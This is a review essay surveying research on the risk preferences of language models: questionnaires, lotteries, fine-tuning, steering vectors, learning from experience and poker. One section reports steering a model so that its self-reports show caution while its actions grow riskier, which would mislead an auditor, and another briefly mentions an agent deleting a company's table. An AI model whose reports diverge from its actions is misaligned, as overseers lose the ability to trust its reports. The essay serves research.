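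Ouyang and colleagues interpret all these results as excessive caution. But a risk-averse forecaster has no reason to expect companies to invest less, because a forecast is not a gamble. The training may have made the model reluctant to commit to anything, which could also explain the 98%. Such training also doesn't always make a model cautious. Current commercial assistants receive training in good conduct too, yet most of those that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to risk neutral on small gambles.

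Wang and colleagues compared models at different stages of training: two base models, which only predict text; two instruction-tuned models; and two with extra training in mathematics or reasoning. Each model answered Grable and Lytton's 13-item questionnaire, which financial planners use, under neutral, bold and cautious prompts. A higher score means more tolerance for risk. The models also chose between pairs of randomly generated lotteries, and the researchers fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices. The last column shows how many new choices the best function predicted.

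| Model | Training | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt | Cautious prompt | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | reasoning | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
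| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | mathematics | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |

Under the neutral prompt, all six models scored "average" for risk tolerance on the questionnaire. This means average for people, though Wang and colleagues call it risk neutral. One item offers a choice of $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option has the highest expected value, so a risk-neutral respondent would choose it and get the item's highest score for risk tolerance.

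The lottery choices differed more than the questionnaire scores. Utility functions predicted the choices of the instruction-tuned models fairly well, and those of the other models less well. Several of the best-fitting functions were not concave, although economists usually assume that people's are. A coefficient such as r would therefore give little information about a base model or the reasoning model, even though their questionnaire scores looked ordinary. One or two models at each stage are too few to establish that instruction tuning generally makes choices more regular. The paper also mentions that reasoning models often failed to reach a final answer, which may have contributed to the 60%.

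### Training towards a chosen utility function

Wang and colleagues then tried to give the models particular risk preferences. They picked a utility function, generated the lottery choices that someone with that function would make, and tested whether a model could learn to choose the same way.

Accuracy on new lotteries did not improve when the prompt included more of these choices, up to 40, or when the instructions were changed. Prompting a model to be bold or cautious could greatly change its questionnaire scores, but it did not control how much risk the model took in lotteries.

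Further training worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the target's choice, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it to make that choice more likely relative to the alternative. DPO was more accurate in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The "ceiling" is the accuracy of a predictor that uses the exact target function. It is below 100% because the target's choices are partly random.

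| Target | Fine-tuning, two options | DPO, two options | Ceiling | DPO, four options | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, r = 1 | 83% | 92% | 94% | 78% | 86% |
| CRRA, r = 0.71 | 84% | 93% | 97% | 79% | 92% |
| CRRA, r = −5 | 92% | 98% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, weak | 73% | 92% | 99% | 82% | 96% |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, strong | 68% | 91% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
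| Prospect theory | 85% | 93% | 95% | 73% | 84% |

The four-option lotteries tested whether the new preference carried over from two-option choices. Much of it did, as accuracy was well above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell most for r = −5, from 98% with two options to 83% with four. At this value, utility grows with the sixth power of the payoff, so the target usually picks the option with the biggest prize. A model that had fully learned this preference would apply it almost as easily to four options as to two.

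The training carried over less broadly to DOSPERT. The model trained towards r = −5 reported the greatest willingness to take financial risks, but answers about ethics, health, recreation and social life changed much less. The training lotteries were all about money, so the model may have learned to answer financial questions boldly. It also rated the activities as less risky than the other versions did. Wang and colleagues interpret this as higher risk tolerance, but in Blais and Weber's terms, a person who becomes more willing to do something because it seems less dangerous has not changed their risk attitude.

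### Deriving a steering vector from choices

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations while the model is running. Adding it can change the output without changing the prompt or the model's weights. Researchers usually compute this vector by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting the average activations for one set from those for the other.

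Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, started from the model's choices instead. They offered Gemma 2 9B two gambles with possible payoffs of $0, $50 and $100 and different probabilities. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and repeated this for 3,000 choices. The model saw no record of earlier rounds. If it values gambles z and z′ at π(z) and π(z′), the method assumes that it switches to the new gamble z′ with probability

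π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

A gamble valued three times as highly as its rival is then chosen three times out of four. Over many rounds, the chosen gambles form a sample in which each type appears in proportion to its value. This method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical sampling technique, and it reveals preferences without assuming a utility function.

The sample can also test theories of choice. If $0 has utility 0, $50 has utility m and $100 has utility 1, a gamble's expected utility is p₁₀₀ + m·p₅₀, where p₁₀₀ and p₅₀ are the chances of winning $100 and $50. One percentage point of the $100 chance is then always worth 1/m points of the $50 chance. On a triangular map of all possible gambles over these amounts, the lines joining equally good gambles must therefore be straight and parallel. In cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's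 model, the lines bend and fan out. Gemma's choices resembled neither pattern.

This was a visual comparison of a smoothed map with one set of prospect theory parameters, so it is weaker evidence than a statistical test. It also doesn't contradict the 94% figure Wang and colleagues report for Llama Instruct. The models were different, and a utility function with the wrong shape can still predict most choices between random lotteries if one option is often clearly better.

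Zhu and colleagues derived the vector by asking Gemma how appealing each gamble was, recording its activations, and using regression to find the combination of activations that best predicted the values from the sampling. They made a second vector from the highest price Gemma said it would pay for each gamble, and a third from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety". They tested all three on four classic choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. Adding either of the vectors based on Gemma's answers made its choices riskier, and subtracting either made them more cautious. The word-list vector had little effect.

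The vectors also changed Gemma's ratings of how risky 150 activities are, such as cheating on an exam. These changes may not reflect a single disposition behind choices and ratings, because the experiment doesn't show that the same vector, added at the same layer, controls both. Zhu and colleagues calculated a separate vector for each layer and used the layer that worked best in each test. For the vector based on sampling, this was layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. The sampling and price vectors also differed, although both came from the same gambles. Their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1 and 0.64 at layer 41. A repeat of the choice test on the smaller Gemma 2 2B was uninformative because the model always took the risky option, with or without steering.

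### The same vector in a questionnaire and a task

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik and colleagues used steering to test whether a model's self-reports and behaviour reflect the same disposition. They added the same steering vector, at the same layers and strength, when the model filled in a questionnaire and when it played a game. Earlier studies had compared answers to different prompts, so the prompts could have caused any mismatch between self-report and behaviour.

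They made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups:

- **Task instructions.** These vectors contrast prompts such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" with instructions to be careful.
- **The model's own choices.** The researchers ranked rounds of a task by how far the model would go, and contrasted the activations for the top and bottom halves. No text about risk-taking was involved.
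- **Descriptions of risk-takers.** These contrast, for example, someone who seeks thrills with someone who prefers calm and safety.
- **Big Five profiles.** These describe the personality associated with risk-taking in people (open and extraverted, but low in the other three traits) and never mention risk.

The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. The behavioural measures came from the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, and the self-reports from DOSPERT and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. For the card task, the researchers read the probability of every possible answer and calculated

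log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

They ran each vector forwards and backwards and recorded the difference between the two results.

Adding any vector to a model's activations disturbs its output somewhat, and some models are far more sensitive than others. Qwen's scores on the card task moved about ten times as much as Ministral's. For each model, Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also added eight vectors pointing in random directions and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their effects. An effect counted only if it went in the intended direction and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from that mean. The table shows how many cells (combinations of method, model and test) passed.

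| Source of the vector | Behaviour: cells passed | Behaviour: median effect | Self-report: cells passed | Self-report: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on Big Five |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | not significant as a group | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 31 of 40, with Big Five profiles | 6.6 |
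| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | (counted above) | 8.9 |

The vectors built from descriptions of people changed what the models reported about themselves but had no measurable effect on their play. Those built from the models' own choices changed their play, with no measurable effect on their self-reports. Making the vectors up to eight times as strong did not remove this mismatch between self-reports and play. At higher strengths, the vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers even made Qwen more cautious in the card task.

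The vectors derived from the models' own choices had little effect on the task they did not come from. One vector from the balloon task multiplied the odds of a high number of pumps by about five, but raised the odds of turning many cards by only 3%. Across all models and methods, just 7% of the effect remained on the other task. A vector that captured a general willingness to take risks should have affected both tasks.

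It is less clear what these vectors represent. The rounds in which a model turns many cards tend to have better odds and payoffs, so the vector may make the model respond as if the current round were more favourable, without changing its willingness to take risks. That would also explain why the effect is limited to one task. Comparing rounds with the same odds and payoffs but different choices would help to show whether the vector reflects willingness to take risks or how favourable the round is.

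The gap between descriptions and behaviour might also come from where Kocielnik and colleagues recorded the activations. They took the description vectors mostly from neutral text, and the task vectors from the point where the model chooses a number. They partly addressed this by putting the same descriptions into prompts. At normal steering strength, the prompts had a median effect 11 times that of the vectors, but the methods ranked in a broadly similar order. For the descriptions, behaviour accounted for a median of 15% of the combined change in behaviour and self-report. This small share supports the finding that descriptions mainly change self-report, but it also suggests that a strong enough description can influence behaviour somewhat.

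### Taking more risk or choosing a bigger number

Only vectors built from task instructions reliably changed both self-report and behaviour, so they offered the best evidence of a shared disposition. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to give a large number. To test how much this mattered, Kocielnik and colleagues made twelve "shortcut" vectors from surface features. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with "Always turn over few cards", and another contrasted large and small numbers in everyday questions, such as how many copies to print. The many-cards vector affected the card task more than the vector built from "Take maximum risks".

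They then removed the shortcuts from each steering vector. If q is a shortcut direction of length 1, the component of vector v along it is v·q, and subtracting it gives

v − (v·q)q

With all twelve removed, the task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, and what remained was no longer distinguishable from the effect of random vectors. They kept more of their effect on self-report, about 65%. The vectors from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect on behaviour.

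This shows that most of the apparent link depended on quantity, but the correction may remove too much. In both games, taking more risk means choosing a larger number, so removing "choose more" could also remove part of a real risk preference. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that these cues may express part of the intended policy. A cleaner test would use a game in which the cautious answer is the larger number, such as choosing how many items to insure.

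In a separate test, the researchers compared the original vectors, with the shortcuts left in. The directions that changed self-report were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour, and removing one set from the other left 92% to 102% of the effect. The separation was incomplete, though, because the losses were much larger when the researchers erased directions from the model's activations throughout its processing instead of only from the added vector. Self-report and behaviour may therefore depend on some of the same later steps, including those that turn an internal signal into a numerical answer.

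### Reporting caution while taking more risk

The near-independence of the two sets of directions makes it possible to combine them. Kocielnik and colleagues took a vector B that changes behaviour and a vector S that changes self-report, and mixed them as

v = (1 − β)·B + s·β·S

where β, from 0.3 to 0.7, sets the share of S, and s is +1 or −1. They rescaled the result before adding it. If one disposition controlled both measures, B and S would push in the same direction. Setting s to −1 would then make them partly cancel, and the mixture would still move self-report and behaviour together.

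With s = +1, the two measures moved together in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, ranging from 69% in OLMo to 89% in Qwen. These figures exclude DOSPERT for Qwen and OLMo because the chosen S vectors did not raise its scores in those models. Including those results lowers the 77% to about 71%. Giving S more weight made opposite movements more common but weakened the effect on behaviour.

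Making a model report less risk-taking while taking more risk was about as easy as making it report more while taking less. A model altered in this way would mislead an auditor who relied on a questionnaire. The change requires access to the model's activations, and the experiment provides no evidence that reports and behaviour diverge like this without intervention. The percentages also count only the direction of the changes, not their size, so a model that reported slightly more caution and became slightly more likely to turn over half the cards would count as showing opposition.

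### Small models and one-shot games

All four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering requires access to activations, which companies do not provide for their most capable models, so it is unknown whether the results hold for those models.

The training experiments also leave open whether the separation is permanent. Wang and colleagues changed questionnaire answers by training on lottery choices, and Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on risky choices can describe themselves as risk-seeking afterward. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training may strengthen an initially weak link. Running the steering tests before and after such training would show whether it creates a direction shared by both kinds of answer or changes each separately.

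The games were also much simpler than the versions people play. In response to a single prompt, each model gave the number of cards it would turn or the number of times it would pump the balloon. It got no feedback, so it could not learn when balloons burst. The balloon score is also less reliable because the researchers calculated it only from bare-number answers, which received about 4% of the models' probability, compared with 98% in the card task.

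## Tasks in which the model must work out the odds

Each game in the steering experiments was a single prompt and gave the models no results to learn from. But an agent that manages a database can learn how often its changes fail only from the results of earlier changes. People treat rare events differently when they learn the odds from experience, and several research groups have tested whether models do too.

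### How people treat rare events

In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between 3 points for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of 4 points and a 20% chance of nothing. The gamble's expected value is 3.2 points. Of the participants who read these odds, 36% chose the gamble. Other participants, who did not see the odds, drew outcomes from each option as often as they liked before making one choice that counted, and 88% of them chose the gamble.

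People who read about the rare outcome, the zero, gave it more weight than its 20% chance deserved, while people who learned about it by drawing samples gave it less. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. Prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight, fits only the choices made from stated odds.

Small samples partly explain why people underweight rare events. If a gamble pays zero one time in five, someone who draws from it seven times has a 21% chance of never seeing a zero and a 58% chance of seeing at most one, which is below the true rate. They may weigh what they saw sensibly and still choose as if the zero hardly mattered. But people also underweight rare events after seeing a hundred outcomes, so bad luck in sampling cannot be the whole explanation.

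### The same gambles as odds and as a written history

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, looked for a similar gap in 20 models and recruited 360 Americans for comparison. Six of the models are intermediate training stages of the open Olmo 3 models, so the 20 are not independent systems. The models and the people chose between the options in three pairs, each presented once as gains and once as losses.

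| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

The researchers stated the odds in one version of the prompt. In the other, they listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, drawn at random using the same odds. They also asked for one of three kinds of answer: a letter alone, a letter with a one-sentence explanation, or a letter with a brief mathematical explanation. With both orders of the options, this made 324 questions, and each model answered each question ten times.

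For the models that reason before they answer (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), choices had a correlation of at least 0.86 with a rule of always taking the higher expected value. For the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlation was below 0.5. Neither group was much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the expected-value rule, which Ge and colleagues attribute to having chosen problems where people tend to depart from it.

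A cautious person can depart from the expected-value rule without making a mistake, although Ge and colleagues call the rule rational. Under CRRA, anyone with an r above 0.27 prefers the chance of 96 to the chance of 100, and anyone with an r above 0.37 prefers the sure 3,500. Both values fall in the range that Holt and Laury label slightly risk averse. The conversational models' choices also depended heavily on which option came first, which is better evidence that they were not calculating.

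All seven commercial models followed expected value less closely when they were given a history of past results instead of the odds. The drop was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. It was also large for most open reasoning models, so training a model to reason does not guarantee that it will use such a history well.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. One of its parameters is the β from Wang and colleagues' choice rule. β is near zero when choices are close to random, and the fitting software allowed it to range from 0.01 to 1,000.

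| | Gains, stated odds | Gains, history | Losses, stated odds | Losses, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 460 | 802 | 1,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 4.8 | 244 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 2.6 | 42 | 14 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 726 | 668 | 1,000 | 585 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 1,000 | 7 | 403 | 0.8 |
| People | 96 | 7 | 0.01 | 7 |

For Claude Haiku, the parameters for risk aversion and probability weighting stayed close to neutral in both versions, while β fell sharply. This suggests that the history made its choices noisier but not bolder or more cautious. The individual estimates are not very trustworthy, though. For people's choices from stated odds, this formula implies a CRRA coefficient of about 0.13, while a more standard version of prospect theory implies 0.96, so the same answers can look almost risk neutral or very risk averse. Ge and colleagues also advise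 against treating the parameters as precise.

A history also changes the problem, because the option that did better in it often has the lower expected value. In 20 draws, one extra win raises an option's average payoff by about 5, whereas the expected values in the first pair differ by only 0.36. A model with perfect arithmetic and a fixed preference could therefore choose differently in the two versions, so a fair comparison has to judge each choice against the history the model saw.

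When people read a history, their choices moved in the opposite direction to the models' and followed expected value more closely. Their fitted probability weights also became more accurate, but they did not underweight the rare outcomes as Hertwig's participants had. This is a reason to distinguish reading a history from learning by experience. A reader sees every outcome of both options at once, without choosing what to sample or losing anything. An agent that learns by acting has to decide whether to try an option again, and one bad result early on may stop it from finding out that the option was good. The study therefore shows how models read a log of past results, which is useful because agents often read logs, but it does not show how models behave while producing one.

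### Explanations that come after the choice

Most models came closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but the conversational models often moved away from it again when asked for a mathematical one. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training only become wordier. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, and a model that writes the letter first cannot base it on a later calculation. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the order matters.

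Reasoning models can calculate before giving the letter of their answer, which may explain part of the difference between them and conversational models. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training also matters. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct behaved like the conversational models, but its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models when the odds were stated. In the Olmo 3 family, the difference was already present after the first stage of fine-tuning, and later stages had no systematic effect.

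### A hundred rounds with feedback

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, learn from experience. In each task, the models chose 100 times between the same two options without being told the odds. The feedback after each round gave what the model had earned and what the other option would have paid. Each model received its history either as earlier messages in the chat or as a complete record in every new prompt. The same tasks were done by 110 people, who could earn a bonus.

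Two of the four tasks offered a sure zero or a gamble with a rare large outcome.

| Gamble | Expected value | People who gambled | Models that gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +1, 10% chance of −10 | −0.1 | 71% | 74% to 90% |
| 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of +10 | +0.1 | 28% | 14% to 49% |

People and models mostly gambled in the first task but not the second, as if the rare outcome hardly counted. No stable risk preference would produce this pattern. A strongly risk-seeking player would gamble in both tasks, a strongly risk-averse player would gamble in neither, and a risk-neutral player who knew the odds would gamble only in the second.

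A simple rule with no risk preference comes within two percentage points of the human averages. Under this rule, a player recalls three past rounds and picks the option that earned more in them. In the first task, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that the three rounds contain no loss of 10, in which case she gambles. In the second, there is the same chance that they contain no win of 10, in which case she declines, so she gambles only 27% of the time.

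The models behaved more as if they remembered only the previous round. Across the four tasks, between 78% and 91% of their choices matched the option that had paid more in the round before, compared with 67% of people's choices. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the gamble once and then went back to it. Horowitz and Plonsky therefore conclude that models and people show the same bias on average, but for different reasons.

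People were most willing to gamble three rounds after the rare loss of 10, then gradually became more wary, as if another loss were due. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to a search for patterns in a sequence that has none. People also switched options more after any surprise. Among those who had just played safe, 58% gambled after seeing the other option lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1. No model showed either effect, so even a simulation that matched the human averages would get the order of choices wrong.

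In another task, one option averaged 4.5 points and the other 3, but each gave more points than the other in half of the rounds. A player who looks only at the last round picks the better option half the time. Three of the four combinations of model and history format picked it about that often, in 50% to 53% of rounds. Gemini with the complete record picked it 61% of the time, close to people's 65%.

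With the complete record in the prompt, any of the models could have averaged the payoffs, but they had to answer with one letter and so couldn't work anything out in writing. Since the commercial reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study made much better use of histories, a current reasoning model might not show this bias at all, and it would be cheap to repeat the experiment to find out.

### Decks, boxes and balloons

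Larger models learned better in another study from the same year. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with 360 people at two Chinese universities. One task required learning the odds, and another displayed them. A third tested adaptation to changing rules and did not measure risk-taking.

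The first task was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 80 cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but carry heavy penalties that make them worse in the long run. The other two, the good decks, pay less but carry light penalties. All five models picked the good decks more often than people did, and most learned faster. People divided their late choices about equally between the two good decks, whereas each model favoured one of them. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the deck with rarer penalties, and the two reasoning models preferred the one with frequent small penalties.

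This looks inconsistent with the single-round memory in the previous study, especially as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are closely related to the models tested there. But these two models are larger, the payoffs were different, and each model received only the results of its own choices. The Iowa task is also well known. Li and colleagues reworded it and changed its payoffs, but a model's choices might still reflect training text explaining that the decks with the largest rewards lose money overall.

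The Cambridge Gambling Task shows the player the odds. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player guesses the colour of that box and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current score. The models almost always picked the more common colour. People did so less reliably when the split was close to even, but they adjusted their bets to the odds much more than the models did. They bet little when the boxes were split six to four, and far more at nine to one. DeepSeek and o4-mini bet around 90% at every ratio, Claude stayed above 60%, and GPT-4o generally stayed below 50%. Gemini usually bet less than 30%, but bet noticeably more when the odds were best.

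Li and colleagues treat the flat betting as a deficiency because in people it accompanies disorders such as addiction and depression. Yet the strategy they use as their standard of optimal play is to bet 95% every time. Expected utility theory shows when a flat bet makes sense. If p is the chance of being right, the best share of the score to bet for a player with CRRA utility and a positive r is

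f = (k − 1)/(k + 1), where k = (p/(1 − p))^(1/r)

At r = 1, the best bet is 20% at a ratio of six to four and 80% at nine to one. With r below about 0.11, the best bet is the 95% maximum at every ratio. The steady high bets of DeepSeek and o4-mini are therefore consistent with a player who is nearly risk neutral and understands the odds. GPT-4o's moderate bets are harder to explain, because a player cautious enough to bet less than half at good odds should bet much less at poor ones.

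Instructions had less influence here than in some lottery experiments. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o 19 variants of each gambling task. Some changed the scores, others used a medical setting, and others told the model to play as a risk-taking or risk-averse person. GPT-4o's pattern of decisions stayed broadly the same.

In an early use of the balloon task on language models, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) included it among seven psychology experiments run on models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The seven best-known models either took no risk at all or risked everything. Llama 2 70B and its chat version behaved in opposite ways but earned the same score. A player who never pumps and a player who bursts every balloon both end up with nothing, so earnings alone could not distinguish the two models.

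Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret the extremes as difficulty in grasping the risk. The sampling method may have contributed, since they set the temperature to zero, which fixes a model's reply to a given prompt. A model that answers "pump" once may give the same answer to each nearly identical prompt that follows, until the balloon bursts. They also found that proprietary models took more risks than open ones with similar features. That difference may reflect a tendency to repeat answers more than a preference for risk. As they point out, nobody had yet shown that language models' scores on these tasks predict their behaviour elsewhere.

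### From judged danger to chosen action

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026) tries to separate a player's beliefs about the danger from the player's willingness to accept it by comparing actions at the same danger rating. One hundred people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did three tasks.

- In the drone task, the player steers across a grid with walls while a hidden wind pushes the drone sideways.
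- In the triage task, the player watches a patient's vital signs change and assigns one of five levels of urgency. The scoring penalises too little urgency more than too much.
- In the investment task, the player sees 60 past price changes for three assets and divides money between them. The share in the most volatile asset indicates boldness.

Each model played 100 randomised rounds per task. The researchers fitted a curve giving the expected action, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest), at each danger rating from 0 to 100. The curve's average height measures the model's risk attitude, and its slope measures how strongly the model responds to danger.

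Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. From most cautious to boldest, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Leaving out Grok 4 because it does not fit makes the pattern look better. But if the rankings were random, the chance of getting three identical orders by dropping whichever model fit worst would be at most 1 in 2,400, so the agreement among the five is unlikely to be a coincidence.

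It could still reflect how the models use the danger scale. Suppose two models see the same patient and assign the same urgency, but one rates the danger at 70 and the other at 40. The first looks bolder because it assigned that urgency at a higher danger rating. A model that rates everything as more dangerous would look bold in all three tasks even if it made the same choices as the others. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, since the method depends on a self-report meaning the same thing in every model.

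The drone task has two further weaknesses. The player rates the danger only after the flight, having seen a summary that includes the number of collisions. Reckless flying can therefore cause a high rating, whereas the analysis assumes that the rating explains the flying. The task also measures caution by how many moves the player makes up or down, compared with moves towards the goal, while the wind is blowing. But the wind pushes the drone horizontally, and the start and the goal are in the same row. Vertical moves cannot correct for the wind and mostly serve to get around walls, so a player who navigates badly and takes detours is scored as cautious. Grok 4's odd ranking on this task may have more to do with its navigation than with its attitude to risk.

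Without the drone task, the claim rests on triage and investment, where all six models, including Grok 4, had the same order. That is respectable evidence for those two tasks, and repeated runs also support the claim for most of the models. When the same situation came up again, Claude Sonnet 4.5's danger ratings hardly varied, and it chose the same kind of action at similar ratings more than 99% of the time, compared with 80% for Grok 4.

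The models' risk attitudes span a narrower range than people's partly because fewer models than people were tested. Six random draws from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and 100 draws span about 5, so six models would show a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same population.

Other experiments found much less consistency. In stated gambles, for example, Kimi K3 was among the bolder of nine models when the tokens were its own and the most cautious when they were a person's. In the steering experiments, a direction that made models pump more hardly changed how many cards they turned. These findings do not directly contradict the stable order in triage and investment, because the designs measure different things. A model can give up more expected value in one setting than in another and still be bolder than the other models in both.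 Kimi K3's rank did change, but the gaps between models were small when the tokens were their own. The steering experiments tested whether one internal direction drives two behaviours, and models could rank the same on both behaviours even if each had a separate cause.

The strongest test would give the same models stated gambles, triage tasks and investment tasks, then compare the models' rankings across the three. It would need to measure danger on a scale with a fixed meaning, such as the estimated chance that a patient will need intensive care within a day.

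### Wrong odds or a different preference

Choices in these tasks depend on both the player's estimate of the odds and willingness to accept them, so an experimenter who looks only at the choices can mistake an error about the odds for a risk preference. In Horowitz and Plonsky's gambles, a small error is enough. Both gambles break even when the rare outcome has a chance of 1 in 11, or 9.1%, and its true chance is 10%. A risk-neutral model that estimates that chance at 8% accepts the first gamble, which is unfavourable, and refuses the second, which is favourable, so it looks bold in one task and cautious in the other.

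Learning well can be just as misleading. A model that learns quickly looks cautious in the Iowa task, because the decks that pay best in the long run also have the smaller penalties, but it looks bold in the balloon task, because understanding the game leads it to pump more. If a new model took fewer risks than its predecessor in the Iowa task and more in the balloon task, better learning would explain both results.

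When a company's agent deletes a table, the remedy depends on this distinction. An agent that underestimates how often changes fail should improve when someone tells it the failure rate, but one that knows the rate and accepts the risk will keep making the same changes.

One way to separate a model's risk preference from its beliefs about the odds is to ask it to estimate the odds. The question may change the choice that follows, as the questionnaires did in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments. With a language model, unlike a person, an experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation just before the choice and asking for the estimate in one copy and the decision in another. Stating the correct odds in a third copy would show how much of the behaviour came from the model's beliefs. Ge and colleagues compared stated odds with histories, but their models had not produced those histories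 by acting.

Another way is to change which option is better, as Horowitz and Plonsky did. A preference for risk should push choices towards the gamble in both tasks, while neglect of rare events pushes them in opposite directions. Neither method covers every error. In longer games, for example, a model may lose track of what has happened and base its choices on an outdated position.

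## Games with other players

In the card, balloon and drone tasks, a model's results depended on its own choices and on chance. In a game, they also depend on other players, who may react to the model's earlier moves. Agents that share a budget or work on the same software also affect one another's results. But a move in a game also reflects what the player expects others to do and how well it understands the rules, so it is harder to infer a risk preference from a move than from a lottery choice.

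### Six models at the poker table

In no-limit Texas Hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and up to five shared cards then appear on the table. Two players must place forced bets, called the small and big blinds, before they act. Players then fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise (increase it). The last player left, or the one with the best cards at the end, wins the pot.

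Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models, most of which now have successors, play this game. They recorded two rates that poker players commonly use. Participation is the share of hands in which a model voluntarily puts in chips before the first shared cards appear, and proactiveness is the share in which it raises at that stage. They interpret high rates as risk seeking and low rates as risk averse.

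Each model first played poker against five copies of itself, in 30 sessions of 100 hands, with 1,000 chips per player and a big blind of 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered about 18% to 23% of hands and raised in 6% to 15%. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% and raised in about 21%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro were in between. The differences between models were larger than the differences between sessions of the same model.

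At mixed tables, with one seat for each model, four of the six played much as before. GPT-5.4 entered and raised significantly more often, and Gemini did both less often. Both could have kept exactly the same strategy and acted differently because their opponents had changed. With five less active players around it, GPT-5.4 would more often have acted after everyone before it had folded, while Gemini would more often have faced a raise. The prompt described only the current hand, so no model had information about who its opponents were or how they had played earlier hands. This explanation is simpler than social polarisation, to which Rong and colleagues compare the result.

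Rong and colleagues then raised the big blind from 10 to 50, 100 and 200 chips while every player still started with 1,000. The last two columns of the table show the average change for each increase, in percentage points, when models played against copies of themselves.

| Model | Hands won at mixed tables | Participation, change per step | Proactiveness, change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | +0.3 | −0.1 |
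| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13% | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 19% | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | −2.3 | −3.7 |

Most models also entered fewer hands when only their own stack shrank to 500 or 100 chips. MiMo's participation fell the most, GPT-5.4 mainly raised less, and Gemini again hardly changed. Rong and colleagues conclude that most models become more cautious when they have fewer chips, instead of gambling to recover.

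### Risk preference or poker strategy

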